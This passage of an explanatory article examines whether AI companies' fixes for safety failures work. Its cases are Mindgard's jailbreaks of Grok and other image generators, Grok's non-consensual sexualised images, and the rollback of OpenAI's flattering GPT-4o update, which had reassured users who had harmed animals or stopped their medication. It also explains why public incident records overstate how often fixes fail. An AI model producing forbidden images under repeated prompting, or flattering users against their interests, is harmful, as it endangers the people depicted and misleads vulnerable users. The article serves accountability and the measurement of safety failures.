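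One forbidden image proves little about how well a system's safeguards work. OpenAI's own tests of another image system found a success rate of 1.1%. If each prompt independently had that chance of producing a forbidden image, a tester who tried 100 prompts would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one. A skilled team that keeps trying will therefore usually succeed, even against a system that blocks almost every attempt. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on testing AI models who was not involved in Mindgard's research, called the contest between safeguards and ways around them "a game of cat and mouse".

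SpaceXAI's Grok had the problem too. In July, Mindgard used a simple prompt to get pictures of nude women and bloody body parts from Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The January failure involved photos of real people, so the July one isn't evidence that the January fix had stopped working. SpaceXAI's terms of service warn users that some requests may lead to sexual or violent content, so the company may have chosen to allow some of what Mindgard counts as a failure.

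### Returning to the old GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, ChatGPT had reassured users who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

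A rollback is quick, and it restores a model whose faults are largely known from public use. OpenAI could also compare the withdrawn and restored versions by running the same prompts through both.

Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives results from such a comparison. The company began adding a sycophancy test to its release process only after the rollback. It called the restored version "more balanced", which leaves room for some flattery. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the earlier failure rate may have been well above zero.

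There is little public evidence that the rollback worked. CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT afterwards whether it thought the reporter was a god. ChatGPT answered that no evidence supported this literally, but offered to explore the idea as a metaphor. One reassuring answer is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three for larger samples.

A short test may also miss this kind of failure. Small changes in the wording of a question can change how far a model agrees with the user (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A reporter who asks one question in a new conversation may get a less flattering answer than someone who has confided in the chatbot for months.

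Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised the same doubt soon after the rollback in his post *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, where he also asked what a test for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The rollback did remove the update that had caused the complaints. For a lasting correction, OpenAI planned broader changes, including giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction during training and letting users choose among several default personalities.

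xAI had no equally simple way back. Its image generator had included a mode for adult content since the launch, so an earlier version might have had much the same problem. It could have switched off the editing of photos of people until it had better safeguards, at the cost of many harmless edits. The nearest thing to a rollback for most flagged outputs is to withdraw the function that produces them.

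### Why failed fixes dominate the public record

These cases include some partial successes. Grok's public account stopped producing sexualised images on the earlier scale, and the GPT-4o update did not return. Ofcom also describes a successful fix to X itself, where it had found that some accounts could open pornographic posts without proof of age. X now consistently restricts posts labelled as pornography for these accounts, and Ofcom has dropped this part of its investigation, though it continues to monitor the age checks. A rule based on a post's label and an account's status is far easier to fix and check than a model's response to every possible request.

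The public cases can't show what share of all fixes succeed, because journalists are much more likely to write about a failure. Let f be the share of fixes that fail, a the chance that a failed fix makes the news, and b the chance that a successful one does. The share of failures among the fixes in the news is then

f · a / [f · a + (1 − f) · b]

A list of public cases could greatly overstate how often fixes fail if failures are more likely than successes to make the news. Suppose companies make 100 fixes and 20 fail. If half of the failures make the news but only one in 40 of the successes does, the public will hear about ten failures and two successes. Failures would make up 83% of the known cases, although only 20% of the fixes had failed. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

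Databases of AI incidents reproduce this bias. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with an entry on the Reuters test, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). The monitor lists the test as an incident because the images harmed people. If Grok had refused all 98 requests, there would have been no harm and no incident to list.

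Many failures are also missing from the public record. Mindgard's report in May drew no public attention until the BBC wrote about it, and someone without a security company behind them might never have reached a journalist. The public cases exaggerate the share of fixes that fail, but they probably include only a small part of all failures.

Companies could correct this impression by publishing how often a failure occurred before and after each fix. In the cases above, OpenAI announced its safeguards against Mindgard's prompt without giving a failure rate, and xAI replied to Reuters with a stock sentence accusing the press of lying.

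Regulators can get such figures if they ask. After negotiations with Ofcom, X committed in May 2026 to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content from British users within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X sends Ofcom its figures every quarter for a year, and Ofcom checks them against its own tests. The first figures met both targets, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal posts. A similar arrangement for a generative model would have to measure how often the flagged content comes back, since a provider can respond to every report on time even if its patch doesn't work.
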